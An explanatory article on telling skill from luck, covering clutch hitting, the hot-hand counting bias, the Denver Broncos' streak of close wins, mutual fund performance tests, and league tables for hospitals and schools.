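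David Grabiner's correlation, quoted by Baseball Prospectus, had a standard deviation of .07. If that is the uncertainty in the correlation, the true value could easily be 0.1. Birnbaum found positive correlations in 12 of his 14 pairs of seasons and couldn't explain why. If positive and negative correlations were equally likely, at least 12 would be positive less than 1 percent of the time, although the average correlation is only about one standard error above zero. With fewer clutch at-bats per player in his data, a spread of .007 would produce a correlation of 0.01 to 0.02, so he and Dolphin don't really disagree.

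In *Clutch Hitting Revisited*, Cramer and Palmer (2008) found an r-squared of .002 between consecutive seasons for 895 batters with long careers, and called it "as inconsequential as it looks". That is fair for forecasting a player's next season. But an r-squared of .002 is a correlation of about 0.045 if the sign is positive, which matches the prediction from Dolphin's estimate, and 895 long careers probably contain enough pairs of seasons to distinguish it from zero. Cramer and Palmer agreed with James that evidence of skill in any particular clutch hitter is very unlikely ever to appear.

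*Persistence of Clutch*, from Baseball Player Won-Loss Records, gives the clearest result. It divides each season into odd-numbered and even-numbered plays, so both halves have the same player at the same age on the same team. Across 55,629 batter-seasons, a player's clutch performance in one half predicted his clutch performance in the other with a coefficient of 0.045, more than ten standard errors above zero. A hitter with a .500 won-loss percentage who rose to .550 in the clutch on odd-numbered plays would be expected to rise to .502 in the clutch on even-numbered plays. His hitting style is also the same in both halves, so tactics may again explain some of this persistence.

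Other studies looked at whole careers. Ruane (2005), in *In Search of Clutch Hitting*, compared 727 players' hitting with runners in scoring position, meaning on second or third base, with their hitting otherwise. He then ran 1,000 simulations in which luck alone produced the differences. The real differences were more spread out than the simulated ones in 884 of them. Ruane found this unremarkable but added that it didn't prove luck was the only factor. Penn Today's *Running with the stats* (2005) describes a study in which a researcher named Fuld identified some clutch hitters among 1,075 players. Even if none of them had the skill, a test that players pass by luck 2.5 percent of the time would pick out about 27.

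In 2018, Pete Palmer and Rob Mains examined clutch hitting in 8,963 player-seasons for Baseball Prospectus and emphasized how much players' results varied from year to year. David Ortiz, who was famous for his clutch hitting, was 2.7 standard deviations better than expected in 2005, 2.3 worse in 2007 and 2.7 worse in 2011. In all, 120 players had at least one season in the top 5 percent and another in the bottom 5 percent. These swings are good evidence that one clutch season means little, but weaker evidence that the skill is exactly zero, because they would be almost as common if the year-to-year correlation were 0.04.

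A manager choosing a pinch hitter doesn't need to know whether clutch hitting is a real skill. FanGraphs' *How to Argue About Clutchness* compared the 15 best hitters of 2023 with the 15 who had improved most at important moments that year, leaving out the three who were on both lists. By August 2024, the good hitters were batting .298 in that season's most important situations, and the clutch hitters were batting .230. Bryce Harper, one of the three left out, had led the league in clutch performance in 2023 but was batting .152 in those situations in 2024.

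### The hot hand and a mistake in counting

Another long dispute concerned the hot hand, the belief that a basketball player who has made several shots in a row is more likely to make the next. Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky tested it in *The Hot Hand in Basketball* (1985). Philadelphia 76ers players made 46 percent of their shots after three hits in a row and 56 percent after three misses, the opposite of what fans expected. But defenders may guard a hot player more closely, and he may take more difficult shots, which could hide a real hot hand.

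The researchers therefore asked 26 college players at Cornell to take about 100 undefended shots each. The players made 49 percent of their shots after three hits in a row and 45 percent after three misses. The difference was not statistically significant, and for about 30 years most psychologists considered the hot hand an illusion. James also doubted it, but in 2004 he suspected that the methods used to argue against it would have found nothing whether it existed or not.

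He turned out to be partly right, for a reason nobody had noticed. In *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* (2018), Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo showed that the comparison was biased. Three flips of a fair coin are enough to demonstrate it. For each possible sequence, take the flips that come immediately after a head and find what share of them are heads:

| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Share that are heads |
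|---|---|---|
| HHH | 2 | 1 |
| HHT | 2 | 1/2 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 |
| THT | 1 | 0 |
| TTH | 0 | – |
| TTT | 0 | – |

The six shares add up to 2.5, so their average is 2.5/6 = 5/12, or about 42 percent, even though the coin is fair. Of the eight flips in the table that follow a head, four are heads. The average is too low because HHH has two such flips, both heads, but counts no more than HTT, which has only one. Sequences with many heads in a row contain more flips that follow a head, and averaging by sequence gives each of those flips less weight.

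The bias is smaller in longer sequences but larger for longer streaks. A player who takes 100 shots with a constant 50 percent chance of making each one can expect to make about 46 percent after three hits and 54 percent after three misses. Without a hot hand, the Cornell players should therefore have shot about eight percentage points worse after hits than after misses, but they shot slightly better. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for the bias in each player's results, the average difference grew to about 13 points in favor of the hot hand, with a standard error of about five.

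Stuart's correlation for close games doesn't have this problem, because he compared teams across the league instead of averaging shares calculated separately from short sequences of wins and losses.

Low power was a problem in the Cornell experiment as well. A 50 percent shooter who takes 100 shots takes only about 12 of them right after three straight hits, so no single player's record could show much. Three straight hits are also weak evidence that a player is hot. Suppose a player is hot 10 percent of the time and makes 60 percent of his shots when hot and 50 percent otherwise. After three straight hits, the chance that he is hot is still only 16 percent. He will make 51.6 percent of his shots after three hits and 50.5 percent after three misses, so a real ten-point effect appears as a difference of about one point.

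Estimates from real games are much smaller than 13 points. *The Hot Hand* (2014), by Andrew Bocskocsky, John Ezekowitz and Carolyn Stein, used tracking data to adjust for the difficulty of each NBA shot. It found that players who had been shooting well took harder shots, but were one or two percentage points more likely to make a shot of a given difficulty. *Hot Shots* (2021), by Robert Lantis and Erik Nesson, found a small hot hand in NBA free throws, which nobody defends, but none in shots from the field. A 2018 study of three Golden State Warriors stars by Alon Daks, Nishant Desai and Lisa Goldberg avoided the counting bias and found no hot hand, but it covered only one season and could easily have missed an effect of one or two points.

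The hot hand may be hard to find in basketball games because defenders adjust to it. *Hot Hand Fallacy* found a hot hand in baseball. It argues that a basketball team can move defenders toward a hot shooter until his chances are no better than his teammates', while a baseball team has far fewer ways to respond to a hot batter. Baseball teams seemed to judge the size of the effect about right, but they overreacted to a batter's last five attempts.

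## How surprising a long run of close wins is

A league-wide correlation near zero doesn't rule out a rare exception, and the Denver Broncos look like one. On November 8, 2026, they beat the Carolina Panthers 26-21 for their 16th straight win in regular-season games decided by one score (eight points or fewer). That broke the NFL record of 15, set by the Indianapolis Colts over 2008 and 2009.

### From Philadelphia to Carolina

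Denver last lost one-score games in September 2025, when opponents beat it with field goals on the final play two weeks in a row. Its streak of one-score wins began in Philadelphia that October. Predominantly Orange's *Broncos one-score game win streak is both awesome and horribly terrifying* (2026) lists the first 12 wins, and four more followed.

| Margin | Wins in the streak |
|---|---|
| 1 | Giants 33-32, Washington 27-26 |
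| 2 | Jets 13-11 |
| 3 | Houston 18-15, Las Vegas 10-7, Kansas City 22-19, Seattle 17-14 |
| 4 | Philadelphia 21-17, Rams 30-26, Kansas City 28-24 |
| 5 | Carolina 26-21 |
| 6 | Chargers 23-17 |
| 7 | Las Vegas 24-17, Kansas City 20-13, Jacksonville 20-13 |
| 8 | Green Bay 34-26 |

Ten of these wins came in 2025 and six in 2026. Their combined margin is 68 points, or a little over four per game.

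Several of Denver's close wins could easily have been losses. Sherman (2026), in *Today in the NFL! The Broncos are the new coin-flip kings*, counts five wins in which Denver came back from at least ten points down in the second half. Against the Giants, it scored 33 points in the fourth quarter, an NFL record, and still needed a field goal at the end. Against the Rams, quarterback Bo Nix threw an interception with 75 seconds left that would have settled the game, but the officials called a penalty on the defender. Denver then scored, and intercepted a pass at its own goal line on the last play. On November 1, Denver led the Chiefs by four and stopped them at its own 1-yard line.

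Denver's next two games did not count as close. It beat the Las Vegas Raiders 38-24, then lost 27-5 in Pittsburgh on November 27. ABC News' *A soggy meltdown for Bo Nix as the Broncos’ 6-game win streak* (2026) reports that Denver's offense scored three points in 13 drives. The loss left the team 8-3, but because the margin was 22 points, it did not end the streak of close wins, which still stood at 16 on December 5.

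### "Not by accident"

After the Carolina game, the Denver Broncos' website collected explanations for the team's close wins in *'We're just comfortable in that moment'*. Nix credited his teammates' toughness and competitiveness. Linebacker Nik Bonitto said they had been in such games before and knew how to handle them. Tackle Mike McGlinchey pointed to the kind of people the team recruits. Head coach Sean Payton treated the streak itself as evidence: "When those things keep falling your way, then that's not by accident."

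The football reporter James Palmer also thinks there is more to the streak than luck. According to 99.9 The Point's *Broncos 15 straight one-score wins tie NFL history mark*, he credits Payton with finding small advantages and the defense with staying calm. While the Chiefs were at the goal line, people from other teams texted Palmer to ask whether Denver would let the Chiefs score, which would have left Denver time to respond. The defense wanted to stop them, and it did. That took skill and nerve, but one success doesn't show that it was the better choice.

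The timing doesn't fit these explanations well. Payton and Nix have worked together since the start of the 2024 season, and Denver won two and lost eight of the ten one-score games before the streak began. If character or coaching wins close games, it should have helped in those games too. Bonitto's explanation fits better, since experience takes time to build, but Denver's experience of close games at that point was mostly of losing them. The team may have learned something in the fall of 2025. It also changed its offensive coordinator after that season, and the wins continued.

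Sherman expects Denver's luck to end. At the start of November its offense ranked 22nd in points and 28th in yards per play, which helps explain why it often had to come from behind. Tanier (2026), in *Denver Broncos Down the Stretch*, agrees that Nix is better in the fourth quarter than in the first half, but doubts that this will last. The fourth-quarter figures are also less independent of the team's record than they look, because a team that wins many games from behind must have played well late in those games, whether or not it has any lasting ability to do so.

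Before the 2026 season, KEYT recommended betting on Denver to miss the playoffs, partly because of its close wins. That bet looks poor now that Denver is 8-3, but the team's scoring margin has shrunk. Denver outscored its opponents by 90 points in 17 games in 2025, or 5.3 a game, and by only 4 points in its first 11 games of 2026. Box Score Audit's *Miami Dolphins vs Denver Broncos prediction and preview* (2026) argues that the team's reputation would be lower without its 6-0 record in close games. In the other five games, Denver went 2-3 and its opponents outscored it by 25 points.

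A harder schedule explains some of the decline. Tanier notes that Denver had the league's third-easiest schedule in 2025 and the second-hardest through mid-November 2026. Sherman concedes that a team that keeps games against the Rams, Seahawks and Chiefs within a score is probably good. But general quality can't account for winning every close game.

### One chance in 65,536

The chance that a team wins all 16 games in a particular run of close games is p^16, where p is its chance of winning each one. A small increase in p therefore makes winning all 16 much more likely.

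| Chance of winning each close game | Chance of winning 16 in a row |
|---|---|
| .500 | 1 in 65,536 |
| .560 | 1 in 10,700 |
| .600 | 1 in 3,500 |
| .650 | 1 in 1,000 |

Even for a .600 team the run looks close to miraculous, and Payton's remark seems hard to dispute.

But these chances apply to one team and 16 particular games, named in advance. As far as anyone knows, nobody predicted in early October 2025 that Denver would win its next 16 one-score games. People noticed the streak because it was already long, and they would have noticed the same streak in Cleveland or in 1987. To judge how surprising it is that some team did this at some point, we have to count all the opportunities teams have had for such a streak.

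### Counting the opportunities

NFL teams have played a little over 13,000 regular-season games since 1970, when the league took its modern form. About half ended with a margin of eight points or fewer. Each of these close games counts in two teams' records, so there have been roughly 13,000 close results across all teams' records.

Now put each team's close games in order, carrying on from one season to the next, and look for runs of at least 16 wins. To avoid counting a long run several times, count only its first game, which has to come straight after a loss. The chance that such a run starts at any given game is then (1 − p) × p^16, and over N games

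expected number of runs = N × (1 − p) × p^16

If every team has an even chance in each close game, this gives 13,000 × 0.5^17 = 0.10, so about one league in ten with this history would have produced a run as long as Denver's. That is still unusual, but thousands of times more likely than 1 in 65,536. The longest run in such a league would typically be about 13.

Real teams do not all have an even chance of winning a close game. Suppose .600 teams played a fifth of the close games. They would contribute an expected 2,600 × 0.4 × 0.6^16 = 0.29 runs. The other teams must average .475, because every close game has one winner and one loser. If they all win at that rate, their 10,400 games add 0.04, for a total of 0.33. The chance of at least one such run is then close to 30 percent.

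The calculation rests on a few assumptions:

- Winning one close game doesn't change the chance of winning the next.
- A team's chance stays the same for the whole run, which usually means about two seasons.
- Playoff games don't count, and ties are rare enough to ignore.

The second assumption is the weakest. Teams change a good deal over two seasons, and a .600 team that slips to .520 halfway through is much less likely to finish the run. So 0.33 is probably a little high for this mix of teams. The two teams in a game can't both win, but that doesn't affect the expected number, because expected values add whether or not the events are independent.

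### The Colts, the Chiefs and the case for skill

One run of 16 is a small sample, but there have been two regular-season runs of at least 15 close wins, the Colts' 15 and Denver's 16. If every close game were a coin flip, we would expect only 0.2 such runs by now, and the chance of two or more would be about 2 percent. This is reasonable evidence that some teams have had a better than even chance in close games.

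Good teams have a better-than-even chance of winning close games anyway, so long runs of close wins suggest close-game skill only if there are more of them than general quality alone would produce. Under the bell-curve model of margins, the usual spread in NFL teams' quality makes their chances of winning a close game vary with a standard deviation of just over .05. The table compares a league with only this variation to one where teams also differ in close-game skill, with a standard deviation of .05, an amount the season-to-season correlations can't rule out.

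| How teams differ in close games | Expected runs of 16 or more | Expected runs of 15 or more | Chance of at least two runs of 15 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2% |
| .600 teams play a fifth of the games, the rest average .475 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 11% |
| General quality only | 0.26 | 0.46 | 8% |
| General quality and close-game skill | 0.52 | 0.85 | 21% |

Two such runs are two to three times as likely if close-game skill exists as if it doesn't, so they should make an undecided reader only somewhat more confident that it exists. Someone who thought there was a one in four chance that skill of this size exists would now put the chance at a little under one in two.

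Even this probably overstates the evidence. The threshold of 15 comes from looking at the record book and drawing the line just below the two longest runs. A fairer test would compare the number of runs of every length, including those of eight or nine, with the number expected from general quality. The shorter runs would provide much more evidence about skill than the top two because there are far more of them.

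The Chiefs' streak is harder to judge because it was counted under different rules from Denver's. Sports Illustrated describes their streak of 17 one-score wins, which ended in the first week of the 2025 season, as an NFL record, and it is longer than Denver's. CBS Sports (2024) reported the 15th of these wins in December 2024, when the Chiefs were 10-0 in one-score games that season, so five must have come from the season before. Three of those five were playoff games, as was the streak's last win, over Buffalo in January 2025. Without those four games, the Chiefs won 13 in a row, which is about as long as we would expect the league's longest streak to be if every close game were a coin flip.

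The Chiefs' 1-9 record the following season is at least as informative as the streak, because it shows that whatever they had been doing right in close games did not keep working for long.

### A case chosen for being extreme

Counting opportunities across the league accounts for the fact that any team could have had Denver's streak, but not for the other kinds of record that could have attracted attention. A team that lost 16 close games in a row would have been just as famous, and including losing streaks doubles the expected number of remarkable runs in a league of coin flips, from 0.10 to 0.20. A similar streak in overtime games, in road games or in another sport would also have been famous. Denver's streak is therefore less surprising than 0.10 suggests, but nobody can calculate by how much, because there is no definite list of the records that might have made headlines.

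This kind of distortion, which arises because a case was noticed for being extreme, is called a selection effect. It also affects estimates of Denver's ability. A winning streak by definition starts after one loss and ends before the next, so its winning percentage is always 1.000, for good and bad teams alike, and can't be used to estimate how good a team is.

A better sample would start at a point that has nothing to do with the results. The arrival of a new quarterback is a natural choice. Since Nix joined the team in 2024, Denver's record in regular-season one-score games is:

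| Season | One-score record |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 1-6 |
| 2025 | 11-2 |
| 2026, first 11 games | 6-0 |
| Total | 18-8 |

Denver's point difference over this period implies that it should have won about 55 percent of these games. A team with that chance would win at least 18 of 26 about one time in ten, so the overall record is good but not remarkable. The streak is astonishing almost entirely because of the order of the results, with most of the losses at the beginning.

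It may be reasonable to leave out the 2024 season if the team was different and its rookie quarterback was still learning how to finish games. But the same argument would let us drop the bad start to any player's career, and every quarterback would look clutch if we counted only the games after he stopped losing. Anyone who makes this argument should say in advance how many seasons of learning to allow, and apply the same rule to all young quarterbacks.

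### What the final score leaves out

In this record, "close" refers only to the final margin, so a late score can move a game into or out of the list.

The win over the Raiders on November 22 is one example. Denver led 31-24 late in the fourth quarter, and the Raiders had a chance to tie, but cornerback Ja'Quan McMillian intercepted a pass and returned it for a touchdown. Predominantly Orange's *5 quick thoughts following the Broncos up-and-down Week 11 victory* (2026) took the play as more proof of how clutch McMillian is. The touchdown also made the final margin 14 points, so the game doesn't count as a close win. If McMillian had gone to the ground after catching the ball, Denver would probably have had its 17th close win.

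The same rule preserved Denver's streak in October. A late touchdown brought the Broncos within three points of the San Francisco 49ers with a little over two minutes left. The 49ers then scored from 56 yards away and won 24-14, a margin too wide to count as a close loss. If the Broncos had tackled the receiver and San Francisco had run out the clock, Denver would have lost by three and the streak would have ended at 12.

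The Chiefs had the opposite experience. In the loss that ended their streak, they trailed the Chargers by nine with just over three minutes left. *Chiefs Fall to Chargers, 27-21, in Season-Opener* (Kansas City Chiefs, 2025) describes how a long pass then set up a 27-yard field goal, which cut the margin to six. Without those three points, they would have lost by two scores and the streak would have continued.

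None of this biases the league as a whole, since every game that enters or leaves the list of close games takes one win and one loss with it. But for a single team, one loss reclassified as close can cut a streak of close wins in half, while hardly changing the team's season-long winning percentage.

Different cut-offs therefore give very different streaks:

| Games counted | Denver's longest run since October 2025 | How it ended |
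|---|---|---|
| Margin of 3 or fewer | 7 | Still going |
| Margin of 7 or fewer | 15 | Still going |
| Margin of 8 or fewer | 16 | Still going |
| Margin of 10 or fewer | 12 | 24-14 loss to San Francisco |
| Margin of 8 or fewer, with playoffs | 11 | 10-7 loss to New England |

A seven-point cut-off makes little difference, because it removes only the 34-26 win over Green Bay. Including the playoffs makes a far bigger difference. In January 2026 Denver beat Buffalo 33-30 in overtime and then lost to New England by three in the conference championship game. If those games count, the streak ended at 11 with that loss, and the current one is only six games long.

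Nix broke a bone in his ankle near the end of the playoff win over Buffalo, and a backup played in the playoff loss to New England. Sherman therefore counts the win but not the loss in Nix's personal streak, which reached 17 with the win in Carolina. This is a fair way to describe the quarterback's record, but it would be odd to use it for the team, particularly if the character of the whole organization is supposed to explain the streak.

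It is sensible to leave out the playoffs because teams play different numbers of playoff games, and only good teams play any. But a supposed ability to stay calm under pressure should show up there if it shows up anywhere. Counting the playoffs would remove the Colts' run from the record book, because they lost to San Diego in overtime, 23-17, in January 2009. Of the three famous streaks, only the Chiefs' would still reach 15. The evidence for skill from the two longest regular-season runs therefore depends partly on the league's record keepers excluding the playoffs, which they did for other reasons.

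### Denver's next ten close games

A fair forecaster should start with Denver's general quality. Its average point difference since the start of 2025 is 3.4 per game, which implies a close-game rate of about .54. The decline in 2026 is a reason to go a little lower, so .53 is a reasonable starting point. Adding 100 average games to the 18-8 record, as in the earlier shrinkage estimates, gives

(18 + 53) / (26 + 100) = .563

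or between five and six wins in the next ten. Using the 278 added games that go with a smaller spread of close-game skill lowers the estimate to .544. Someone who insists on counting only the 16 wins of the streak, with 100 added games, still gets no higher than .595. All three round to five or six wins, so the forecast doesn't depend much on who is right about the Broncos' character.

At a win rate of .56, the possible results are spread widely:

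| Record in the next ten close games | Chance |
|---|---|
| 9 or 10 wins | 3% |
| 6 to 8 wins | 50% |
| 5 wins | 23% |
| 4 wins or fewer | 24% |

A losing record would be ordinary and would not show that the team had lost its nerve. Denver's earlier luck does not make later losses more likely, so there is no reason to forecast a collapse like the Chiefs'. The chance of winning at most one of the ten is about 1 in 270.

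The streak will probably end soon. At the same win rate, Denver has a 44 percent chance of losing its next close game and a 69 percent chance of losing at least one of the next two. On average, it would win a little over one more close game before losing one. The streak has about a one in ten chance of reaching 20. These figures slightly understate Denver's chances in the first few games, because its December schedule begins with three opponents it should beat, and a favorite keeps some of its advantage even when a game turns out to be close.

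Denver had six regular-season games left after the loss in Pittsburgh, and about half of NFL games are close, so its next ten close games will probably last until late in the 2027 season. By then the roster will have changed again. The estimate of Denver's win rate in close games should rise from .563 to .588 if it goes 9-1 in those ten, and fall to .559 if it goes 5-5.

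## The same question about fund managers, hospitals, schools and forecasters

In a league of 32 football teams, some team will usually have a superb record in close games, even if no team has a gift for winning them. People choosing a mutual fund face the same problem on a larger scale, because the United States has thousands of funds and some will beat the market for years by luck. Patients, parents and intelligence agencies also have to judge hospitals, schools and forecasters on limited records. The methods used for sports teams work for all of these, with some complications: funds close, hospitals treat different kinds of patients, and successful forecasters get extra help.

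### Mutual funds compared with a world without skill

A fund's alpha is the difference between its average return and that of a comparable passive investment, which holds a broad mix of stocks without trying to pick winners. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, estimated alphas for 3,156 actively managed American stock funds from 1984 to 2006. They adjusted for each fund's tilt toward small companies or cheap stocks, so that owning a type of stock that happened to do well didn't raise a fund's alpha.

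They then simulated funds with a true alpha of zero by subtracting each fund's estimated alpha from its monthly returns, which left the returns just as variable. They drew 273 months at random from the 273 in the period, allowing repeats, and estimated every fund's alpha again. They did this 10,000 times. Each run used the same months for every fund, because funds with similar stocks tend to have good and bad months together.

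The table shows their results as t-statistics. A t-statistic is a fund's alpha divided by its standard error, so a fund doesn't rank high just because its returns are erratic.

| Position among the funds | Simulated, true alpha of zero | Actual, after fees | Actual, before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | −1.71 | −2.84 | −2.19 |
| 50th percentile | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 90th percentile | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.59 |
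| 95th percentile | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| 99th percentile | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

A manager needs some skill to have a true alpha of zero after fees, because the fund has to earn back those fees. Most managers had less skill than that. Funds at the 90th percentile beat their benchmarks by more than 3.3 percentage points a year, but in about 90 percent of the simulations, the fund at that percentile did better. Only the top 2 or 3 percent of real funds did as well as simulated funds at the same percentiles.

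Before fees, the real t-statistics were more spread out than the simulated ones at both ends, so some managers do seem to be better than others. Fama and French estimated that true alphas have a standard deviation of about 1.25 points a year. The typical standard error of one fund's alpha was much larger, at 3.4 points. The reliability of a fund's record is then roughly

R = 1.25² / (1.25² + 3.4²) = 0.12

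The average fund had 112 months of returns, so K, the length of record at which skill and luck contribute equally, is 112 × 3.4² / 1.25² = 829 months, or 69 years. If a fund beat its benchmark by 5 points a year before fees for 112 months, shrinkage reduces its estimated alpha to 0.6 points a year. If it charged the average fee of about 1.3 points a year, its investors should still expect to do worse than the benchmark. These figures are rough because funds differ in age and volatility.

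A league's teams win half their games on average. Active investors as a group similarly match the market before costs, because one investor's gain over the market is another's loss, but they fall behind it after costs. The money in these funds earned 0.13 percentage points a year more than its benchmark before fees and 0.81 points less after them. A fund's after-fee record relative to its benchmark should therefore be shrunk toward a number below zero.

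### Counting the skilled funds

In *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (2010), Barras, Scaillet and Wermers estimated how many funds had a true alpha above zero after costs. They started with each fund's p-value, the chance that luck alone would produce an alpha at least as far from zero as the one measured. If a fund's true alpha is zero, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Funds with real positive or negative alphas should mostly have p-values near 0. Nearly all funds with p-values above 0.5 should therefore have zero alpha, and doubling the number of funds in that range gives an estimate of the total number with zero alpha.

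The next step is to subtract the lucky funds. In the researchers' example, 75 percent of funds have zero alpha, and 5 percent of those look significantly good by luck, which is 3.75 percent of all funds. If 5.6 percent of all funds look significantly good, the remaining 1.8 percent or so must be skilled.

The method classified 75.4 percent of 2,076 funds from 1975 to 2006 as zero-alpha after expenses, 24.0 percent as unskilled and 0.6 percent as skilled. The skilled share was too small to distinguish from zero, down from 14.4 percent in early 1990. Before expenses, 9.6 percent of the funds were skilled.

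Success may also make a fund's later results worse. Among the funds that attracted the most new money, 18 percent were skilled in the five years up to that point and 2.4 percent in the next five. Luck probably inflated the first figure, because investors tend to choose funds with high returns. But a larger fund is harder to run well, since its purchases push up prices and its manager needs more good ideas. Winning close games doesn't create this problem for a football team.

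### Could these tests have found skill?

Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, objected that the method has too little statistical power and that its results contradict each other. If 75 percent of funds break even after expenses of about 1 percentage point a year, at least 75 percent must have a positive alpha before expenses, but the same method had found a positive pre-expense alpha in only about 10 percent.

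In their simulations, the method misclassified 65 percent of funds with a true alpha of plus or minus 2 points a year as zero-alpha, and 90 percent of funds with an alpha of 1 point. Barras and colleagues had tested the method on simulated funds with large alphas and 384 months of returns, but real funds averaged about 150 months. More months per fund reduce this bias, though slowly, while adding more funds doesn't.

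In their reply, *Reassessing false discoveries in mutual fund performance*, Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2020) reported that data through 2018 reduce the error for 2-point funds from 65 to 32 percent, so the method still misses about a third of them. Fama and French estimated that only about 11 percent of funds have before-fee alphas that far from zero, and smaller alphas are harder to detect. The 75 percent figure for zero-alpha funds is therefore probably too high.

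Fama and French's test also had too little power to detect skill, according to Harvey and Liu's *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (2022). Each simulation drew from all 273 months, including those before a fund existed, so a fund with 23 months of real returns could end up with as few as 11. Such short histories sometimes produce very large t-statistics, so the simulated funds looked too good and real funds had trouble beating them. An earlier test by Robert Kosowski and colleagues reported skill too often. In simulations without any skilled funds, some versions of it reported skill about 40 percent of the time instead of the intended 10 percent. Harvey and Liu's corrected test gives a result between those of the two earlier tests.

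Even a well-designed test can fail to detect skill in fund returns. In one of Harvey and Liu's simulations, some funds were skilled, but the best version of the test detected this only 22.4 percent of the time. The best skilled fund's estimated alpha averaged about 11 points a year, but the luckiest unskilled fund's was higher. Skilled managers may well exist, but an investor would struggle to identify them from their returns.

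### Funds that win and lose together

Recent rankings seem to support luck. Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, in *U.S. Persistence Scorecard*, followed 334 funds that invested in large companies and ranked in the top half of their category in 2021. If each year's ranking were random, 6.25 percent would stay in the top half for the next four years. Only 4.5 percent did, which Ganti and colleagues take as evidence of luck. The yearly counts suggest something more complicated:

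| Year | Funds in the top half every year so far | Expected if rankings were random |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 334 | 334 |
| 2022 | 196 | 167 |
| 2023 | 23 | 84 |
| 2024 | 17 | 42 |
| 2025 | 15 | 21 |

Random rankings would halve the group each year, but almost everyone dropped out in 2023, and most of the few who were left then stayed. The likely reason is investment style. Funds that owned cheap, slow-growing companies did relatively well in 2022, and funds that owned fast-growing ones did much better in 2023. Many managers therefore did well in the same year and fell behind in the next.

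The same thing can make luck look like skill. Of the large-company funds in the top quarter in 2023, 29 percent stayed there in both 2024 and 2025. If rankings were random, about 6 percent would have. The previous year's edition reported 0 percent for the same test. Fund managers are unlikely to have become so much more skilled in a year.

Between 2020–22 and 2023–25, 49 percent of the large-company funds in the worst quarter moved to the best quarter, while 6 percent of those in the best quarter stayed there. Regression toward the mean can't explain this, because it doesn't make funds that had done badly more likely than funds that had done well to reach the best quarter.

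S&P Dow Jones Indices, which publishes these rankings, also found that 79 percent of funds that invest in large companies did worse than the S&P 500 in 2025. The Investment Adviser Association's *Active Management Performs Much Better Than SPIVA U.S. Scorecard States* (2026) announced a study by three finance professors arguing that S&P's comparisons with its indexes understate active funds' performance. Both sides have a commercial interest, since the association's council of active managers supported the study and S&P earns money from its indexes. The dispute matters less for the persistence figures, because they compare funds with one another.

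### The funds that disappear

Many funds don't last long enough to have a long record. Armour, Gorbatikov and Kowara (2026), in *US Active/Passive Barometer*, followed the 485 active funds in one large category, those holding a broad mix of big American companies, over 20 years. At the end of 2025, 177 of them (36.5 percent) still existed. About 31 of those had beaten the average passive fund, which is 17.5 percent of the survivors but only 6.4 percent of the original 485. Studying only the surviving funds would therefore overstate the success rate almost threefold.

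The distortion arises because bad funds are more likely to close. Ganti and colleagues found that 23 percent of the worst-performing quarter of American stock funds over one five-year period merged or closed in the next five years, compared with 10 percent of the best-performing quarter.

To see how large the effect could be, suppose no fund has any skill and luck gives their ten-year alphas a standard deviation of 3.4 points a year. If companies closed the worst 38 percent, the share that disappeared from this category over the past decade, the survivors would appear to beat the market by about 2 points a year. Real closures depend less strictly on returns, so the actual distortion is smaller.

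Failures can also disappear before the public sees them. Fund companies often start new funds privately and open those with attractive returns, whose early returns then enter the databases. Fama and French reduced this problem by including a fund only after it reached $5 million in assets. They also started their sample in 1984 because about 15 percent of funds in earlier years reported only annual returns. A study of monthly returns would have left out those funds, which earned 5.29 percentage points a year less than the others.

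An NFL team doesn't close after a 3-14 season, so the standings include every failure. But coaches lose their jobs, so a list of current coaches' career records has the same bias as a list of current funds.

### Hospitals and schools

Governments publish hospitals' death rates and schools' exam results, and newspapers turn them into rankings. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996) say in *League Tables and Their Limitations* that a fair comparison needs a suitable measure of results, a measure of what patients or pupils were like at the start, and an allowance for statistical uncertainty.

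Starting conditions matter more here than in sport. A league gives its teams roughly similar schedules, but one hospital may treat much sicker patients than another. Statisticians adjust for age and illness, but they can't measure everything. Counting more patients averages out luck but doesn't remove unmeasured differences in how sick they are, which can last for years. A hospital's death rate can therefore stay high even if its care isn't bad, so persistence is weaker evidence of skill for hospitals than for football teams.

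Uncertainty is a problem even when the patients are alike. Marshall and Spiegelhalter, in *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, studied live birth rates at fertility clinics and concluded that ranks are "extremely unreliable" summaries of performance. A calculation with invented but reasonable numbers shows why.

Suppose 50 clinics each perform 200 treatments, and their true success rates average 20 percent with a standard deviation of 3 points. Luck has a standard deviation of sqrt(0.2 × 0.8/200), or 2.8 points, so the reliability is 0.53. A clinic with an observed rate of 24.1 percent would rank about eighth. Its shrunken estimate is 22.2 percent, with a 95 percent range from 18.1 to 26.2 percent, so its true rank could be anywhere from about second to 37th.

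Small clinics are more likely than large ones to appear at the top or bottom of the table. A clinic with a true success rate of 20 percent has an 11 percent chance of recording 28 percent or more over 50 treatments, but about a 0.4 percent chance over 200. Marshall and Spiegelhalter warned that comparisons can unfairly penalize small institutions or give them too much credit.

Some official tables now avoid exact ranks. Medicare, the American health program for older people, classifies hospitals' death rates for several conditions as better than, worse than or no different from the national rate. Its statistical model also moves the rates of hospitals with few patients toward the average. England's National Health Service reports whether each hospital trust had more deaths than expected, fewer, or about as many. Goldstein (2014) reviews the multilevel, or hierarchical, models behind many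 such comparisons. The same kind of model can group a football coach's seasons.

Bands like these leave most institutions in the middle. After shrinkage, only about three of the 50 clinics in the example would have a 95 percent range that excluded the average. But a rating of "no different" doesn't show that a hospital is average. A small hospital could be dangerous and still have too few patients for anyone to tell.

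School tables have the further problem that parents need to predict results roughly seven years after those in the table. A child in England usually starts secondary school at 11 and takes the main exams, GCSEs, at 16. Parents apply the year before the child starts, using results that are already about a year old. If schools' true effectiveness had a correlation of 0.9 from one year to the next, and each year's changes were independent, the correlation over seven years would be 0.9^7, or about 0.48. Even a perfect measurement of a school's effectiveness in the year the table covers would then be only a moderate guide to its effectiveness when the child takes GCSEs.

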